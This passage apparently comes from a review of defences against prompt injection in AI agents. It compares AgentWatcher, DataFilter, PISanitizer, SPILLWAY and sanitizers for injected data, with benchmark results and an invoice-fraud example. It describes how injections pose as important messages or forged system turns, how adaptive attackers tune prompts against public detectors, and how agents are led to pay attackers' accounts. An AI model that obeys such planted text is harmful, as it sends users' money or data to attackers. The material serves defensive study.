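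1. **Find the influential text.** A language model reads the task, the context and the proposed action. AgentWatcher measures how much attention the action's tokens pay to each token in the context, averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads (the parts that link tokens to one another). It then finds the stretch of 10 tokens with the highest average.
2. **Keep the surrounding words.** AgentWatcher keeps the 150 tokens before that stretch and the 50 after it, so that it doesn't cut an instruction in half. It repeats the search until it has three separate passages, which contain up to 630 tokens in total.
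3. **Judge the passages.** A second language model receives the passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. One rule defines an injection as text that tries to take control away from the original task. Another allows instructions that the agent needs to follow to complete the task. The model gives a short explanation and a verdict, and quotes any injection it finds.

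AgentWatcher runs after the agent has chosen an action, so it isn't purely an input filter and has information that a normal one lacks. For example, a request to transfer money is more suspicious if the agent is about to make a transfer that the user didn't ask for.

The researchers compared AgentWatcher with other detectors on AgentDojo, on the WASP test of web-browsing agents, and on summaries of long government reports. The table shows some of the results. Its AgentDojo figures are for the attack that imitates an important message.

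| Detector | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success | WASP tasks completed, no attack | WASP attack success | Attack success, long reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73% | 22% | 99% | 31% | 86% |
| PromptGuard | 40% | 13% | 99% | 26% | 86% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 80% |
| DataSentinel | 70% | 14% | 42% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 73% | 7% | 99% | 4% | 23% |
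| AgentWatcher | 71% | 1% | 99% | 2% | 6% |

PromptGuard made no difference on the long reports, and PIGuard made little. PIGuard, which the NotInject researchers designed to reduce false alarms, also caused a web agent to fail almost all of its harmless tasks. DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction along with the suspect text and raises an alarm if the model fails to follow it. It stopped most attacks on the long reports, but when there was no attack, it lowered the average quality score of the summaries from 0.31 to 0.07.

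AgentWatcher did best overall, but selecting the influential passages explains only a small part of its performance. When Wang and colleagues gave its judge the whole context instead, attack success was unchanged on AgentDojo and at most 7 percentage points higher on six sets of long texts. The judge also did well before its special training. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a general safety model that follows written policies, also did much better than PromptGuard and PIGuard on the long reports. A language model that reasons about explicit rules therefore seems to handle long texts better than a small classifier, even without help finding the right passage.

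AgentWatcher's main drawback is the time it takes. Each check took 8.2 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so checking every step of a 50-step task would add almost seven minutes. Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands or using passwords. This is sensible for an agent that spends money or changes files, but AgentWatcher could then miss an injection that only makes a summary misleading, because writing a summary wouldn't normally count as risky.

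### Attackers who test the detector

The attackers in PIDS-Bench get no feedback from the detector, so they don't adapt their prompts to it. As Nasr and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against attackers who adapt to it. Detectors that anyone can download are especially vulnerable, because an attacker can test prompts privately until one gets a low score.

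A classifier can still reduce the number of common attacks that reach the model, because many attackers copy known prompts and never test them against the defence. Google also found few advanced attacks when it searched the web.

Alarms are also useful for monitoring, even when the filter blocks nothing. An attacker who has to experiment on the live service may trigger many alarms before finding a prompt that works, and the company can look for accounts with unusually many. Bedrock's option to report attacks without blocking them can provide these alarms without turning away harmless users. This monitoring won't reveal an attacker who tested elsewhere and succeeds on the first attempt.

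## Filters that rewrite what tools return

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize fifty customer reviews, and one reviewer has added a line addressed to AI assistants. If a filter blocks the whole page, the injection fails, but the user doesn't get the summary. Anyone who can post a review could then stop assistants from reading that page. Agents have the same problem with an email they must answer or a bill they must pay, because the text they need is in the same message as the text they should ignore.

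A sanitizer can delete suspicious lines from a tool result and keep the rest. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes every instruction to an AI system, so it doesn't have to decide which ones are malicious. The paper reports that this cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 34% to 3% without making the agent less useful. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) looks for sentences that don't fit the user's request. Any such filter is hard to get right because some instructions in a document are part of the task. DataFilter uses a trained model to recognize these, while SPILLWAY relies mostly on fixed rules.

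### How DataFilter learned to delete

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy out a text without its injections. Two of them had also worked on StruQ. Their filter works in three steps:

1. The application gives the filter the user's instruction and the untrusted data, separated by a reserved token.
2. The filter writes the data out again, leaving out anything it takes for an injection.
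3. The application sends the user's instruction and the cleaned data to the main model.

The main model needs no changes, so the method also works with hosted models. When a tool returns JSON, the application filters each field name and value separately and then rebuilds the structure, because filtering the whole string sometimes produced invalid JSON.

The training examples came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The researchers took the 19,000 examples that pair an instruction with a text to work on. They kept one clean copy of each and made three attacked copies by inserting an instruction from another example, in a different style each time. The correct output was always the text without the insertion. Training minimized

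loss = −log P(clean text | user's instruction, data),

which is large when the filter gives the correct clean text a low probability.

Early versions of the filter sometimes deleted an injection and then made up the rest of the document, because they had reverted to continuing the text instead of copying it. In training examples that contained injections, the researchers therefore removed the last third of the harmless text in 10% of cases, the last half in another 10%, and all of it in 15%. The correct output stopped at the same point, which taught the filter not to complete unfinished text. They also added a new end token because some outputs had repeated endlessly.

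This training makes invented text less likely but can't rule it out, since the filter still generates every word it passes on. It could in principle miscopy a digit of an account number, which a filter that only marks passages for deletion can't do.

### Attack success, completed tasks and cost

The researchers tested DataFilter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. The table shows results for the attack that poses as an important message.

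| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 81.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 25.9% |
| DataSentinel | 36.6% | 45.1% | 36.7% |
| Sandwich | 82.5% | 68.3% | 21.8% |
| Tool Filter | 68.0% | 62.1% | 6.9% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 67.1% | 2.5% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 72.5% | 0.2% |

Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool result, and Tool Filter makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside text. PromptArmor, the closest alternative to DataFilter, asks a general model to quote any injection and then deletes the matching words. The researchers had to rebuild PromptArmor because its code wasn't public.

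DataFilter's advantage was larger against injections with no override phrase. On InjecAgent, these injections succeeded 34.4% of the time against GPT-4o without a defence, 11.2% with PromptArmor and 2.0% with DataFilter.

DataFilter also left the quality of GPT-4o's answers unchanged on AlpacaEval2, a general test of following instructions. But only 208 of that test's 805 examples include any data to filter, so this is weak evidence that the filter preserves useful text.

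Wang and colleagues estimated from published prices and server speeds that DataFilter would add less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, making a GPT-4o task 17.5% slower and a GPT-5.1 task 4% slower. The delay should grow with the length of the tool results, because the filter has to write out everything it keeps.

Independent results are less favourable. *PISmith* (2026) reports averages over 13 benchmarks run on the small model Qwen3-4B. DataFilter lowered accuracy from 74% to 63% when there was no attack, and cut the success rate of directly worded injections only from 63% to 37%. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested DataFilter and seven other defences, and concluded that current defences often work on some tasks but not on others.

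Adaptive attackers mostly defeat the filter. Simple attempts to persuade the filter to pass an injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. When a strong language model repeatedly revised the attacks, using the method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, 83% succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 100% without a defence. Some successful injections were worded as a necessary step in the user's task.

### The instructions a task depends on

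DataFilter needs the user's request to identify which instructions belong to the task. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a version that didn't receive the request. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. Such a filter would also delete the items on a to-do list that the user had asked the agent to complete.

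The finished version still makes this mistake occasionally. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies from a file of recipes, and the filter deleted some of the cooking steps for spaghetti carbonara. The agent could still have found the cookie ingredients, but a user who wanted to cook the pasta would have received an incomplete recipe.

In another task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and DataFilter failed to remove an injected instruction to transfer $30,000. Bills are expected to contain payment instructions, so comparing the text with the user's request didn't expose the injection. Using the request can help the filter keep useful instructions, but it can also make the filter keep an injection that resembles the task.

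*PISanitizer* (2025) takes the opposite approach and ignores the user's request. It tells a helper model to do whatever the document says, has it generate a single token, and measures which words received the most attention. If the attention is strong enough, it deletes those words and repeats the process up to five times. In tests with long documents, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, and performance without an attack didn't change. But the tasks were question answering, summarization, code completion and finding passages, which don't normally require the model to act on instructions in the document. The results are therefore weak evidence that the method would leave a genuine to-do list or payment request intact.

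### SPILLWAY checks the text and the destination separately

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, accept that a filter will miss some injections and add a second check on where each action goes. Their sanitizer uses fixed rules and no model. It removes four kinds of text from tool results:

- forged system or user messages, along with the words inside them;
- blocks in the format of AgentDojo's standard injection;
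- text that addresses the agent about its task or answer, or dictates a tool call;
- claims that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account.

These rules work on the text itself, so they can remove a forged message whether or not the tokenizer would have given its markers reserved identifiers. But when the sanitizer finds a clause addressed to the agent, it deletes everything from there to the end of that tool result. If a long web page has an injection in its first line, the user could lose nearly the whole page, much as they would with blocking.

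The second check relies on how tools label their data. For example, an email tool returns the sender's address in a separate field from the body. An attacker can write anything in the body but usually can't choose the sender field. SPILLWAY collects the addresses, accounts and names from such fields before the model reads the result.

When the agent proposes an action, let X be the recipients or accounts in it that appear in tool results but not in the user's request. Let I be the values collected from the labelled fields, and F the values that appear in free text. The check allows the action if

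X ⊆ I and X ∩ F = ∅,

that is, if every value in X came from a labelled field and none also appears in free text. A reply to an email's sender normally passes. If the user asks the agent to send a report to an address in some meeting notes, the basic check refuses, because the address appears only in free text.

Some fixed rules make exceptions for destinations that the user described indirectly. A language model running locally can also restore certain refused actions, but only if it judges that the user's task implies the recipient and that the user asked for the action. It never considers a recipient or account found in text the sanitizer removed, and it can't approve giving a new member access to a workspace.

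These checks cover only where an action goes. They wouldn't stop an agent from sending false information to the right person.

### What each part of SPILLWAY adds

Lim and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack 2,847 times across three models. No attacks succeeded against SPILLWAY, while an average of 30.5% succeeded without a defence. Under attack, the agents completed 47.4% of their tasks with SPILLWAY and 41.7% without it. Without an attack, SPILLWAY lowered the completion rate from 54.0% to 52.2%. It added less than half a second and less than one model call per task.

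The gain under attack came entirely from GPT-4o mini, which completed 61% of its tasks with SPILLWAY and 42% without it. The two Qwen models' completion rates were about one percentage point lower with SPILLWAY.

The researchers tested the parts separately on one of those models, Qwen3-8B.

| | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success, no defence | 18.1% | 44.8% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
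| Tasks completed under attack, no defence | 40.3% | 41.9% | 22.9% | 43.4% |
| Tasks completed, destination check and sanitizer | 37.5% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 41.2% |
| Tasks completed, full system | 43.1% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 38.2% |

The destination check alone stopped every attack in all four sets of tasks. Adding the sanitizer raised the share of completed tasks by 10.5 percentage points on Slack and 10 on travel. An agent that has read an injection may keep attempting the attacker's task even though the check refuses each attempt, so removing the injection helps it return to the user's task.

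The local model that can restore refused actions helped on banking, but adding it to the other two parts barely changed the overall average. It was also unsafe without the sanitizer, approving a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill and allowing an attacker's address into a meeting invitation.

Slack shows the cost of strict checks. Even with no attack, Qwen3-8B completed 47.6% of its Slack tasks with SPILLWAY and 61.9% without it.

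### How much depends on rules written for the benchmark

One of the sanitizer's rules matches the format of the injection in the main test. That rule would probably never match a real attacker's text, so the main test is poor evidence of how well the sanitizer recognizes injections. The rule may explain some of the recovered work on Slack and travel, but Lim and colleagues report no test with it switched off. It doesn't explain the zero attack success on Qwen3-8B, because the destination check reached zero there without the sanitizer.

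An earlier version of SPILLWAY let through four of 389 injections that an automated attacker had optimized against another defence. The researchers used these four to write rules about addresses and changed payee accounts, after which none of the 389 succeeded. On two further sets of 144 banking attacks that they hadn't used to write the rules, two attacks succeeded in one set and none in the other. This is a fair sign that the rules work beyond the original examples, although half of the injection texts in the second set were the standard template.

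Developers also have to tailor the destination check by specifying which tools only read data and which arguments name a recipient or account. Lim and colleagues used a list of 19 argument names for AgentDojo and added six for a second benchmark. A company would have to do the same for its own tools, and if it left out an argument, the check might miss a destination.

No attacker in these tests adapted to SPILLWAY. The researchers replayed attacks written for other purposes, including one set from a trained attacker, which succeeded 0.6% of the time on average. As with OpenRouter's patterns, rewording an injection could get it past the sanitizer. The destination check would be harder to evade because it depends on the address or account, not the surrounding wording.

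### When the false content is data

An injection can work without a command if an agent mistakes its text for trustworthy data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. For example, the body of an email may be laid out so that the model reads part of it as a second email from a colleague. The agent still does what the user asked, but acts on false information about who wrote what.

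Their definition makes the difference from a command clear. Let M(I, T, U) be a model's response to the instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U, and let A be text that an attacker adds to U. An injected command succeeds if

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U),

so the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. Injected data succeeds if

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U),

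so the model responds as if the text came from a trusted source, such as the email service's own record of the sender. The invented skills that applicants hide in résumés are also false, but a model that believes them hasn't mistaken where they came from.

On AgentDojo, an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed 0.2% of injected commands but fell for 49.1% of the data attacks. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 filter flagged 326 of 935 injected commands and none of the 108 data attacks.

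Choi and colleagues also tested a sanitizer that removes the punctuation a model might read as the boundary between two records. Models treat many imitations of these boundaries as real, so the sanitizer has to remove a wide range of characters. The table gives the range of results across six models on 157 test cases.

| | Data in JSON | Web page elements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack success, no defence | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% |
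| Attack success, sanitized | 0–3.0% | 0–26.7% |
| Correct answers without an attack, no defence | 81.2–84.8% | 97.8–100% |
| Correct answers without an attack, sanitized | 67.9–72.3% | 67.2–80.6% |

Sanitizing lowered each model's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points on JSON and 17 to 31 on web pages. The removed characters also occur in web addresses and file paths, which some tasks needed. Choi and colleagues call this defence impractical. That seems right for a coding agent, but an application that only reads plain prose might lose much less accuracy.

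Adding an unpredictable code to each genuine field name did less damage, lowering accuracy by at most about 7 points, and it cut attack success on JSON to 3% or less. In the agent tests, it reduced attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent included in a total.

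### An invoice with a genuine payment request

Suppose a printing company emails a customer an invoice for 320 euros. The email gives the due date, asks the customer to transfer the money to a certain account, and links to a copy of the invoice. The customer tells an agent to pay the invoice. The table shows what each filter would probably do, based on the published rules and training methods rather than tests.

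| Part of the email | DataFilter | SPILLWAY's sanitizer | Removing punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and due date | Keep | Keep | Keep the words |
| Request to transfer the money | Probably keep | Probably keep | Keep the words |
| Link to the invoice | Probably keep | Keep | Damage the address |
| Notice of a new bank account, if included | Probably keep | Delete, with the account number | Keep the words |

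DataFilter would probably keep the payment request because it fits the customer's instruction. If the customer had asked only for a summary of the week's email, the filter would be less likely to keep the request, and the summary might leave out how to pay.

SPILLWAY's sanitizer would probably keep the request too, since it addresses the customer, not the agent. But the destination check would at first refuse the payment, even to an account the customer had paid before, because the account number appears in the body of the email. The local model could then approve the payment, unless an earlier rule rejected it because the account number came in a sentence that reads like an instruction. If the company really had changed banks, the agent wouldn't see the new number. The customer could solve either problem by typing the account number into their own request, since the check accepts destinations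 that the user names.

A fraudster could send the same invoice with a different account number. This email would contain no commands to the agent beyond those in the genuine one, so DataFilter would probably keep it too. SPILLWAY would again refuse the payment at first, but the local model might approve it because the customer did ask the agent to pay the printer. Neither filter can determine from the email which account belongs to the printer, so the customer would have to check the number against an earlier invoice or call the company.
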